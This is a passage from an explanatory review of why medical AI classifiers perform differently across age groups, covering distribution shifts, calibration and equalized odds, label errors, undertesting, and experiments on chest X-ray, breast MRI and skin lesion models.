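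To miss diabetes at the same rate in both groups, a clinic would need different thresholds, such as 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. It would then screen some White patients who were unlikely to benefit and turn away Asian patients at higher risk.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision rule treats people alike if it applies the same standard at the margin, where a patient only just qualifies for a test. Error rates also depend on everyone further from the margin, so they can differ even when the standard is the same. The paper uses data on reoffending in Florida to show how error rates can mislead. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, although the predictions ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Discarding enough information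 about Black defendants made the false positive rates equal, but lowered their AUC to 0.57, barely better than chance.

The mix of clear and borderline cases in an age group depends on the model's inputs as well as the patients. More informative inputs move estimated risks away from the group's average and towards 0% or 100%. For example, an old patient whose X-ray is borderline might be a clear case on a CT scan.

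### Four ways age groups can differ

Suppose a model gives each patient the correct risk for the inputs it receives. Which fairness criteria will it meet? Pfohl and colleagues show that this depends on how the groups differ, and they distinguish four simple cases:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different inputs, but any given inputs carry the same risk in both. The clear and borderline X-rays are an example.
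- **Outcome shift:** the groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs carry a different risk. The same blood pressure might lead to more strokes in old people because of damage that nobody has recorded.
- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group, but sick people look the same in both groups, and so do healthy people.
- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common, but its signs differ between the groups. The blood marker is an example.

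The first two cases suit problems where the inputs are causes of the disease, such as smoking, and the other two suit those where the inputs are its effects, such as shadows on an X-ray. Real age groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

The table shows which criteria the best possible model is certain to meet. "No" means the model may fail the criterion, and usually will.

| Difference between groups | Calibrated by group, age not given | Equalized odds, age not given | Calibrated by group, age given | Equalized odds, age given |
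|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | No | Yes | No |

If the model knows the patient's age, the risks it predicts are accurate at every age in all four cases, but its sensitivity and specificity may differ between ages in any of them. They are guaranteed to be equal across ages (equalized odds) only under label shift, and only if the model doesn't use age. Even a bad model then meets equalized odds, because sick patients have the same distribution of inputs at every age, and so do healthy patients.

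Under label shift, using a patient's age can create a gap in accuracy between age groups. Suppose the blood marker from the earlier example works equally well at both ages, with a separation of 2.0, and that 10% of the young and 30% of the old are sick. A model that ignores age uses one cut-off and has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The best model that uses age requires stronger evidence to flag a young patient, because disease is rarer in the young. If it flags everyone who is more likely sick than healthy, sensitivity is 46% in the young and 72% in the old, while specificity is 98% and 92%. It makes fewer mistakes in total than any single cut-off could, and its risk estimates are accurate for both groups, but it misses more than half of the sick young people.

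Using age should improve the predictions in every case except covariate shift, where the other inputs already contain everything age could add. The age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off is an example of the benefit. In simulations with 50,000 training cases for each kind of difference, Pfohl and colleagues found that overall accuracy improved as expected when the model knew a patient's group, but often either sensitivity or specificity rose while the other fell. The blood marker shows the same trade-off when old patients get their own cut-off.

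Leaving age out may make little difference if the other inputs reveal it. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the groups' inputs barely overlap, a model without group membership as an input behaves much like one with it. A program can estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray, so an X-ray classifier that never receives a date of birth may still fit the right-hand half of the table better than the left.

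### Comparing like with like

An evaluator can check how much of a performance gap comes from the mix of patients by adjusting the groups to have the same mix and then comparing them. Pfohl and colleagues weight some patients more heavily than others until the whole population resembles the group of interest. They then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group.

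In the X-ray example, suppose there are 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients. Of all 2,000, 60% have clear images, and the model is right for 85%. To match the old patients' mix of clear and borderline images, the evaluator counts each clear image as two thirds of a patient and each borderline image as one and a half. Clear images then make up 40% of the weighted population, as they do in the old group, and accuracy falls to 80%. This equals the model's accuracy for the old patients, so the mix of images explains the whole gap.

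An evaluator should choose what to match on based on how the age groups differ. Under covariate shift, matching the groups on the model's inputs explains the accuracy gap. Under label shift, matching them on the share of sick patients explains it, if the model doesn't use age. Neither match is enough under outcome or presentation shift. If the model is the best possible one with age as an input, matching the groups on the distribution of its risk scores explains any gap, but this only shows that a given score corresponds to the same chance of disease in each group.

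A bad model can pass the test, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the developer had too few borderline images to train on, and the model is right for only 55% of them at either age, when 70% was possible. Accuracy becomes 87% in the young and 71% in the old. Weighting again explains the whole gap of 16 points, because the model is equally bad on borderline images at both ages. But the best possible model would have a gap of only 10 points. Better training would have removed the other 6, which arise because the model's defect lowers accuracy more in the old, who have more borderline images.

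Matching patients on the model's inputs also can't explain an accuracy gap between ages when those inputs reveal age. If X-rays of older and younger patients rarely look alike, there are few comparable patients to weight, and under the theory any gap counts as a result of differences in the images, whatever caused it.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For predicting income, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between groups. For predicting who had public health insurance they generally did not, and telling the model a person's race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. So the same set of groups can differ in one way for one task and in another way for the next. All these results also assume that the data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model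 and that the labels are right. (Separately, some researchers ask whether the route by which age affects a prediction is itself fair.)

### AUC within age bands

When age itself predicts disease, the AUC within an age band can be far lower than the AUC for everyone, as it was for QRISK3. The blood culture study gives a more exact account, because Huang and colleagues measured how much of their model's AUC came from comparing adults with children.

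The AUC was 0.800 for all patients of known age, but 0.679 among adults and 0.663 among children. Comparing patients only with others in their own age group gave a combined AUC of 0.676. A model that used only whether a patient was an adult had an AUC of 0.721, higher than the full model's AUC within either group.

The AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of patients. The published counts imply that about 56% of the pairs in this study matched an adult with a child. To reach the overall AUC, the model must have ranked about 90% of these mixed pairs correctly, but always ranking the adult higher would have been right for 89% of them. Nearly all of the model's success on these pairs could therefore have come from adults having positive cultures seven times as often as children.

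So the overall AUC overstates how useful the model would be to a doctor on a children's ward. The drop within each age group doesn't show an age gap, though, because the figures for adults and children are close. It also doesn't show that the model misjudges risk within the groups. The average predicted risk was 13.8% for adults, compared with an actual positive culture rate of 14.3%, and 2.3% for children, compared with 2.0%.

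Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, found the same pattern when they predicted high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey. The AUC was 0.890 overall, but 0.760 at ages 15 to 44, 0.742 at 45 to 64 and 0.746 at 65 and over. They reasonably attribute the drop to the narrower range of ages in each band rather than to a fault in the model.

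They also argue that the model isn't just a substitute for age, because it still had an AUC of 0.864 after they removed age from the inputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the remaining inputs included the model's second most important one, an estimate of kidney function whose formula uses age. Huang and colleagues, whose model's AUC fell only to 0.788 without age, were more cautious. They note that other laboratory results, and which tests doctors ordered, may also indicate a patient's age.

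*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested models that predict how well nursing home residents will manage everyday activities. For one set of models, the AUC for predictions a year ahead was 0.808 in residents under 60 and 0.717 in those aged 80 and over. The models may work less well for the oldest residents, or those residents may be more alike and therefore harder to rank.

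Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested a way to tell these explanations apart. The evaluator simulates each patient's outcome many times from the model's predicted risk, so a patient with a 20% risk becomes sick in about 20% of the simulations. The AUC for these simulated outcomes is the AUC the model would have in that group if its predicted risks were exactly right. If the group's real AUC is low but close to this benchmark, the mix of patients explains the low value. A real AUC well below the benchmark means the model is wrong about who is at risk.

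In one simulation, the predictor had the same effect in both groups but varied less in the second. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, but the benchmark was also 0.88 in the largest samples, so the model was still correct. In another, the predictor varied more in the second group but had a weaker effect. The AUC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark was 0.96, so the model had become wrong even though its AUC hadn't changed.

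Both patterns appeared in real data on deaths after head injury. A model developed in one trial had almost the same AUC in two other studies, 0.68 and 0.69, but the benchmark was 0.69 in the first study and 0.77 in the second. The model therefore performed about as well as its predicted risks allowed in the first study and was substantially wrong in the second.

Evaluators could calculate the same benchmark for each age band to check whether a model's risks are right for those patients, given the inputs it uses. But a low benchmark wouldn't prove that old patients are hard to tell apart. In the marker example, a correct model using only the first marker would have an AUC of 0.80 in old patients, matching its benchmark. Adding the second marker would raise both the AUC and the benchmark to 0.92.

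## Can the data alone show whether a gap comes from bias?

The data alone usually can't show whether a gap comes from bias. The calculations in the last section depend on two assumptions, that the recorded diagnoses were right and that the patients in the dataset resembled those doctors would later use the classifier on. If either assumption is wrong, the calculations can be wrong in either direction about whether the classifier is fair. Two different causes can even produce identical records, in which case collecting more records of the same kind won't show which cause was responsible.

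### Three ways for age to matter

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) starts with a simple account of how a medical image gets its label. A disease produces signs in the image, such as a shadow on the lung, and the patient's age produces others, such as thinner bones. Someone then records a diagnosis, which becomes the label. If age has no other connection with the disease or the diagnosis, then once the classifier has the signs of disease, the signs of age don't help it predict the label.

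Age helps predict the label if it is linked to how common the disease is, to the signs it produces, or to how people assign the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues call these disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation. A difference in annotation means that doctors or software apply different standards at different ages. Pfohl and colleagues included differences in prevalence and presentation in their four cases but assumed that the labels were correct.

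Jones and colleagues call any of these links fair if the classifier should use it and unfair if it should not. Their example of a fair link is the one between age and Alzheimer's disease. Age is a real risk factor for the disease, so a classifier that reads brain scans should use it and would be less accurate if forced to ignore it.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is their other age example. Osteoporosis and similar diseases are more common at some ages than others, so doctors may reasonably give different diagnoses to a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same CT findings. Their examples of unfairness concern other groups: patients of different races with unequal access to a skin clinic, patients in different places whom doctors send for ultrasound at different stages of disease, and patients whose reports are in English or Spanish, where the labelling software works better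 on the English ones. The table adapts the scheme to age, with invented examples in the last column.

| What differs with age | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people. | Doctors send patients over 85 to a memory clinic only when dementia is obvious, so nearly all those in its records have it. |
| Presentation | Dense breast tissue hides more tumours in younger women. | Doctors refer old patients for scans later, so their scans show more advanced disease. |
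| Annotation | Doctors consider age when deciding whether a scan shows osteoporosis. | Radiologists dismiss a faint shadow as normal ageing in old patients but investigate it in young ones. |

### How different causes can leave the same records

Suppose 1,000 patients aged 40 and 1,000 aged 80 have the same faint shadow on a chest X-ray. Doctors diagnose pneumonia in 400 of the younger patients and 300 of the older ones. Perhaps old scars often cause the same shadow, so it is less likely to mean pneumonia at 80. Or perhaps 400 of the older patients had pneumonia too, and doctors missed 100 of them.

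The dataset contains the same images, ages and diagnoses either way. A classifier trained on it will learn to predict a risk of 40% for the younger patients and 30% for the older ones. If scars explain the difference, both figures are right. If doctors missed a quarter of the cases in older patients, the figure for that group is 10 percentage points too low, but the classifier would still appear perfectly calibrated when tested on other records from the same hospital. Adding a million more records would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not reveal the missed cases.

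Petersen and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot detect label bias from purely observational data. Jones and colleagues claim more generally that, for any dataset, someone could construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well, and that a method that suits one account may be wrong for another. Anyone who measures or corrects bias therefore has to assume something about how the data arose, whether or not they state it.

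Jones and colleagues accept that statistical tests can still sometimes identify the cause when researchers can narrow the possibilities to a short list, though they think medical imaging is usually too varied for that. A different kind of data can also help. If doctors had given CT scans to a random sample of the older patients with a shadow, the scans would have shown whether about 30% or about 40% of them had pneumonia.

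### Would the difference persist in an unbiased setting?

Jones and colleagues suggest judging whether a link with age is fair by imagining the classifier in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link would remain. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease is fair because the disease would still be more common in old people. If a link exists because radiologists dismiss shadows in old patients, it is unfair, since they would no longer do so in that setting. The fairest classifier is then the one that would perform best if all the unfair links were gone.

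*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) contains a result that supports part of this reasoning. If a classifier's future patients resemble its training data in every respect, including any faults in the labels, then removing age information that the classifier would otherwise have used must discard something that helps it predict. Removing it can improve predictions only if the link with age weakens or disappears when doctors use the classifier.

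The rule works well for clear cases but has two weaknesses. The first is that it is ambiguous about past injustice. Suppose many of today's 80-year-olds have lung disease because their employers exposed them to asbestos. Without that wrong, the disease would be rarer in old people, so the rule might seem to require the classifier to ignore age. But these patients are ill, and a classifier that ignores age could miss their disease. The rule gives a sensible answer only if "unbiased" means diagnosing today's patients without prejudice, not diagnosing them as if their past had been fairer.

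It also needs a prior view of what unbiased medicine would look like. If doctors everywhere treated memory loss at 85 as normal, that practice would persist in every hospital that bought the classifier, but that wouldn't make it right. An evaluator would have to ask what doctors ought to do, which is often the point in dispute. Jones and colleagues call their rule a simplistic guide and expect that a medical ethicist will often have to judge which links are fair.

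### Errors in the labels

The best evidence on label errors by age comes from Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. A radiologist read 1,200 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, that labelling software had marked "No Finding", meaning no sign of disease. The radiologist agreed with the software only 64.1% of the time. Agreement differed significantly by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, but it did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained were also worst at ranking the older patients, so they suggest that bad labels may partly explain the age gap.

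The check probably exaggerates the difference in label quality, because it covered only reports the software had labeled "No Finding". The software gave that label to 63% of the X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40, but to 23% of those of patients over 80. Suppose that, at any age, it gives the label to 90% of truly clear reports and 20% of the others. If 60% of young patients' reports and 20% of old patients' reports are truly clear, its "No Finding" labels will be right 87% of the time for the young and 53% for the old. But its error rates across all reports will differ much less, at about 14% for the young and 18% for the old.

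The radiologist saw only the written reports, so the check could not reveal anything the original radiologists had missed in the images. Zhang and colleagues add that old patients' other illnesses may make their reports harder for both software and people to label. The same illnesses could make the X-rays harder to read, in which case the bad labels and bad predictions would share a cause.

The effect of label errors on an age gap depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of patients at every age, but 5% of young patients' labels and 20% of old patients' labels are wrong at random. Measured against those labels, its accuracy will be 86% for the young and 74% for the old. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the label errors. With enough data, the classifier can learn the right rule despite random errors.

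Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the classifier learns them. As Rafferty and Rajan point out, it can then score well against flawed labels but fail in real use. Petersen and colleagues treat the errors that Zhang and colleagues found as mostly random, but checking only the "No Finding" labels can't establish that. Such a check would miss any cases where the software reported disease in healthy patients.

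To measure the damage from systematic labeling errors, Jones and Glocker changed the labels of a random 25% of the sick patients in one group from sick to healthy. They trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them against the original labels. In the age comparisons, the altered group was patients aged 60 and over.

The damage from mislabelling one group depended on how easily a program could identify that group from the image. A program that can do so may learn a separate rule for the group, including the errors. Otherwise it has to use much the same rule for everyone, and correct labels from the other group dilute the errors. Programs told patients over and under 60 apart with an AUC of about 0.80 from skin images, 0.81 from images of the retina, and 0.92 to 0.93 from chest X-rays. Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy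 where the AUC was below 0.9, and increasing harm to the mislabelled group above that. Underdiagnosis of old patients in the training data is therefore a greater threat to chest X-ray classifiers than to the other two kinds. The researchers could detect the harm only because they had kept the original labels for comparison.

When researchers lack better labels, they sometimes check a classifier against a later event that nobody has to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier's scores with whether patients died in hospital and how long they stayed. If a score means the same thing at every age, patients of different ages with the same score should have similar outcomes. Outcomes differed by age at the same score, most clearly for length of stay, but the researchers couldn't tell whether faulty labels or different care for old patients explained the difference.

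Their figures show why such substitutes work poorly for age. About 90% of the X-rays of patients over 80 came from someone who survived the hospital stay, compared with 97% for patients aged 18 to 40, so by this measure the oldest patients were the sickest. But they were also the most likely to have a total stay under ten days (71%, compared with 69% of the youngest group and 63% of those aged 60 to 80), which would make them look the healthiest. Some of these stays may have been short because the patient died soon after admission or moved to a nursing home. Among patients with clear chest X-rays, an 80-year-old is also more likely to die in hospital than a 30-year-old, so a difference in deaths doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

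### Disease that nobody tested for

Many medical datasets count untested patients as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". Such a difference can be reasonable, since doctors should test more often where disease is more likely. "Undertesting" means that doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk.

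Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting would create a gap in how well a classifier ranks patients by risk, and checked the theory in simulations where they knew who was really sick. Undertesting one group created no gap if the groups were otherwise alike, because the classifier couldn't tell them apart. If one group had a higher risk, undertesting it created a gap that grew as doctors missed more cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, with a difference in AUC of at most 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases. But AUC measures only ranking, so the predicted risks for that group could still be far too low.

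The risk of most serious diseases rises with age, so undertesting usually does more harm to old people than to young people. Chang and colleagues compared patients by race rather than age. In records from a Boston hospital, they found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to have several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. They note that this doesn't prove undertesting, because the groups may have had different risks of disease.

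They also found that a gap can arise when the signs of disease differ between groups and doctors' reasons for testing don't match those signs. Infection in old age is an example, because many older patients with an infection have no fever. Suppose 200 of 1,000 old patients have an infection. Doctors test only the 120 with a fever and record the other 80 as healthy. A classifier trained on those records flags 108 of the 120 and 8 of the 80. Its measured sensitivity is 90% (108 of 120), but its true sensitivity is 58% (116 of 200), and the 8 untested patients it flagged count as false alarms.

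Here a genuine clinical difference has caused the label bias. Infections are harder to notice in old patients, so doctors miss more of them, and the records then make the classifier look better than it is. The question of whether the gap comes from biology or from bias would have no single answer.

### Who is in the dataset

Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the groups differ in something else that affects accuracy. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the women are older than the men. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 75% of those 65 or older, whatever their sex. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men are 65 or older, its accuracy will be 81% for women and 85.5% for men. An evaluator who compared only the sexes would think it worked less well for women, when the difference is entirely due to age.

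An age gap can come from something other than age, such as an old scanner at a hospital with mostly old patients. Comparing patients scanned on the same machine would remove that effect. But adjusting for everything that differs between ages could hide a real gap. Older patients tend to have more additional illnesses, which make diagnosis harder, so the gap might vanish if an evaluator compared only patients with the same number of other illnesses. That adjustment would help explain the gap, but the classifier would still be less accurate for the typical 80-year-old.

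Hospitals also differ in whom they X-ray. Zhang and colleagues report that in CheXpert, the Stanford collection, 12.5% of X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 had a label for collapsed lung, compared with 5.0% for patients over 80. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, the shares were 3.6% and 2.9%. The same software labelled both collections, so the difference probably comes from which patients the hospitals treated and scanned, or from how their radiologists wrote reports. A classifier trained at Stanford could learn to rate a collapsed lung as more likely when an X-ray appears to show a young patient, and that would be much less useful in Boston.

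### The dispute over missed disease in the young

These problems came together in an argument over *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained classifiers on three public image collections and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the classifier labelled healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, one of the three collections, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

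Patients under 20 had the highest rate of any age group in MIMIC-CXR and in the combined set, and those aged 20 to 40 had the highest in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, patients over 80 had the highest rate, and they accounted for only 1% of the images. The NIH patients are unusual because they come from a research hospital that admits people whose illnesses its scientists are studying.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers were selectively calling these patients healthy, since noise alone would have increased both kinds of error. They warned that such classifiers could amplify doctors' existing failure to diagnose some groups.

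Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the study could not support this conclusion, partly because prevalence differed between age groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had a "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that using a single threshold for everyone, as the study did, should by itself produce different error rates when groups differ so much.

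In the blood marker example from the last section, disease was rarer in the young but the marker worked equally well at both ages. The best possible model missed a larger share of the sick among the young than among the old, and raised fewer false alarms among the young. Of the people it cleared, about 6% of the young and 12% of the old were sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported the same combination in young patients: more missed disease, fewer false alarms, and a lower chance that a cleared patient was ill. A difference in prevalence can therefore produce the whole pattern without faulty labels or poor training, though this doesn't prove that it did so in their results.

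Bernhardt and colleagues' other main objection was that the training and test images came from the same collections and so shared any faults in their labels. In the pneumonia example, suppose doctors had missed 100 of the 400 older patients with the disease. A classifier that had learned to miss the same patients would look accurate because its answers matched the labels, while one that correctly identified all 400 would seem to have raised 100 false alarms. The reported gaps can be trusted only if the test labels were right, but then the training labels would be right too, and the classifiers couldn't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

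This is a strong objection to the claim that the classifiers inherited doctors' mistakes. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the classifiers missed more disease in young patients, which could be true for other reasons, including the choice of threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not suggesting the classifiers were fair.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that their labels might already contain doctors' biases and that the labelling software could be a large source of error. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because a group is harmed if a program misses more of its disease merely because the disease is rarer in that group. Prevalence may explain why a program misses a sick 19-year-old, but it doesn't show that the program treats her fairly.

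*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) was a second critical letter. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, reports that the original researchers accepted points about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software, among others. They still maintained that the datasets contained biases that developers must deal with before doctors use such programs.

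The three researchers who wrote the first letter tested part of their argument with a colleague. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) studied gaps by race and sex in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than white and Asian patients in CheXpert, and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR, so age could account for some of a racial gap. The researchers resampled the test images to balance the groups for age, prevalence and race. This removed part of the gaps, so the mix of patients did matter, as the letter had argued, but it didn't fully explain the differences. The study used age only to balance the groups, so it did not explain the age gap itself.

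Glocker and colleagues also found that examining a classifier's internal features can mislead. Earlier researchers had inferred that a disease classifier was probably using patients' race because a program could work out race from those features. But a classifier can carry information about race or age without using it in its diagnoses.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, found the opposite age pattern in MIMIC-CXR when they used a different measure, AUC, which was much worse for older patients. So in the same collection, classifiers do worst on young patients when judged by missed disease at a single threshold, but worst on old patients when judged by how well they separate sick from healthy. Much like the critics, Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to consider how the data arose before trying to close a gap, and write that some gaps may be clinically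 justified, for example because older patients have more illnesses.

Newer classifiers show similar differences. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that learns from images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Since a difference in prevalence can produce that pattern by itself, finding it in another model doesn't settle the dispute.

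Better labels for a few thousand patients would help more. These could come from same-day CT scans if researchers chose the patients at random from each age group. If they scanned only patients whose doctors were worried enough to order a CT, the labels would again depend on whom doctors decided to test. Having new radiologists reread the X-rays without being told the patients' ages would be cheaper but less reliable, because a radiologist can often tell from the image that a patient is old.

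## What have experiments found when they tried to separate the causes?

Researchers who train their own classifiers can change one suspected cause of an accuracy gap between ages and see whether the gap changes. They can even out the number of patients of each age, replace good labels with bad ones, or make a classifier carry less information about age. These experiments suggest that having too few patients of some ages often doesn't fully explain the gap. Some researchers have concluded that the rest of the gap is biological, but their experiments don't establish this.

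### Equal numbers of young and old patients

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, looked for the cause of an age gap in breast MRI. Their programs outlined tumours, a task known as segmentation, in women who all already had cancer. This is a different task from diagnosis, but the same causes can produce an age gap in both.

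They rated each outline with the Dice score, which measures its overlap with a reference outline. The score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If two outlines each cover 100 units and share 73 of them, the score is 0.73.

The dataset, MAMA-MIA, suits this question because each of its 1,506 scans has two reference outlines, one from a panel of 16 radiologists and one from a program trained on other data. A companion paper, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), found that the machine outlines matched the experts' less well in younger women. Its figures imply that about 21% of the machine outlines for women under 40 were among the best quarter, compared with 29% for women over 55. But age explained only about 1% of the variation in quality between scans.

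Parikh and colleagues trained models on data from 1,047 women, with 349 from each of three age groups, to rule out unequal group sizes as a cause. They then varied the labels and the mix of cases. The table gives average Dice scores.

| Training data | Scored against | Up to 40 | 40 to 55 | 55 and over | Gap, youngest to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
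| Expert outlines | Machine outlines | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Some machine outlines for the youngest | Expert outlines | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Some machine outlines for the oldest | Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | Expert outlines | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Machine outlines only | Expert outlines | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

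When the researchers used expert outlines for both training and scoring, the gap was 0.040, so having fewer young women in the data wasn't the whole cause. When they scored the same model against the machine outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056, or 40% larger. They call this the "biased ruler" effect. The machine outlines were less accurate for young women, so a correct outline of a young woman's tumour lost more points for differing from the machine outline.

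Parikh and colleagues warn that flawed labels could hide harm to young patients, although in their experiment the labels exaggerated it. But flawed labels do hide a gap when the model has learned the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of doctors who missed pneumonia in old people.

Training on machine outlines widened the age gap to 0.066, even when results were scored against the expert outlines. Scores fell at every age, but by 0.051 for the youngest women and only 0.025 for the oldest. Developers who use one program's output as training labels for the next could therefore widen an age gap without noticing.

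The other two experiments are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers replaced an expert outline with the machine's only where the two agreed closely and both expert reviewers had rated the machine's version good. They concluded that label quality had no meaningful effect on the gap. But the swapped labels were already nearly the same, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect. The gap also rose to 0.057 when they swapped labels for the oldest women, a slightly larger rise than the one they call the biased ruler effect.

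In the other experiment, they sorted cases into easy and hard, mainly by how well the machine had outlined the tumour, and gave every age group 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones. The gap barely changed, at 0.036. They concluded that young women's tumours are "intrinsically harder to learn". A simpler possibility is that two categories are too coarse, and that a typical "hard" case is harder in a young woman than in an older one.

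All these gaps are uncertain. The spread of individual scores implies a margin of error of about 0.03 either way on the gap of 0.040. Parikh and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero but reported no test of whether the gaps differed from each other, so small changes between experiments may be due to chance.

Tumour size doesn't seem to explain the gap. Tumours in the youngest group were on average 66% larger than those in the oldest. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that the Dice score penalizes missed tissue more heavily in small structures. Missing 10 units lowers the score to 0.86 for a 40-unit tumour, but only to 0.99 for a 400-unit tumour. Larger tumours should therefore have raised young women's scores and may have hidden part of the gap.

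The usual explanation for the lower scores in younger women is dense breast tissue, which can blur the edge of a tumour. Neither paper reports a measurement of density. Scores for women aged 40 to 55 were almost the same as for younger women, and only the oldest group had higher scores, which would fit a change around menopause. But dense tissue could also make the radiologists' outlines less accurate in younger women. If so, label error would account for part of the 0.040 gap.

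### Changing the mix of ages

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained classifiers to tell skin cancers from harmless lesions using three mixes of patients: mostly young, balanced and mostly old. Each mix had equal numbers of cancers and harmless lesions, and of men and women. They tested the classifiers on 1,020 other images spread evenly over five age bands, and repeated the process five times with different selections of images.

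The AUC tended to fall with age whichever mix they used, and patients aged 50 or under always had the best results. Sex gaps did depend on the mix. In a parallel experiment with seven mixes, from all male to all female, classifiers trained mainly on men did better on men, and the standard classifier did about equally well on both sexes after balanced training. Raumanns and colleagues concluded that sex gaps come mainly from unbalanced data and that age gaps have other causes, such as wrinkles and uneven pigment that mask the signs of cancer in older skin.

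The shares they report for each age band imply roughly these numbers of training images:

| Mix | Up to 50 | 51 to 60 | 61 to 70 | 71 to 80 | Over 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly young | 1,659 | 1,422 | 948 | 474 | 237 | 4,740 |
| Balanced | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 | 4,120 |
| Mostly old | 117 | 235 | 470 | 704 | 822 | 2,348 |

The strongest evidence comes from the set with mostly old patients. The classifier did best on patients aged 50 or under even though the set contained seven times as many images of patients over 80, so a shortage of old patients can't explain that result.

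However, the training sets differed in size as well as in their mix of ages. The mostly old set was half the size of the mostly young one and had no more images of patients over 80 than the balanced set did, so the experiment can't show how much a large increase in old patients would help. More images did seem to help patients aged 71 to 80, for whom two of the three types of classifier did better with 824 training images from that age group than with 474. The age gap was also smaller after training on the mostly old set, though partly because results for the youngest patients got slightly worse.

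The youngest band may have been easier because it covers ages 0 to 50, while the next three bands cover ten years each. Most of its cancers came from patients close to 50, but its harmless lesions came from patients of all ages up to 50. A classifier could therefore rank many pairs of cancers and harmless lesions correctly just by giving the higher score to the older-looking skin, even if cancer is no easier to see on young skin.

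One version of the classifier also estimated age. Its estimates had a correlation with true age of between 0.35 and 0.71 within the youngest band, depending on the training mix, but never above 0.105 within the other bands. Raumanns and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven spread of ages complicates their results.

They ran no significance tests because they considered five repeats too few for the tests to be reliable. Each age band had about 204 test images per repeat. If half of those were cancers, an AUC of 0.85 from a single repeat would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way. A decline that appears under all three mixes is unlikely to be chance, but small differences between neighbouring bands mean little.

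### Does the classifier use age as a shortcut?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Age is an awkward case because it can be a shortcut and a real risk factor at once. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for it, using chest X-rays from the NIH collection and a classifier for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The test has four steps:

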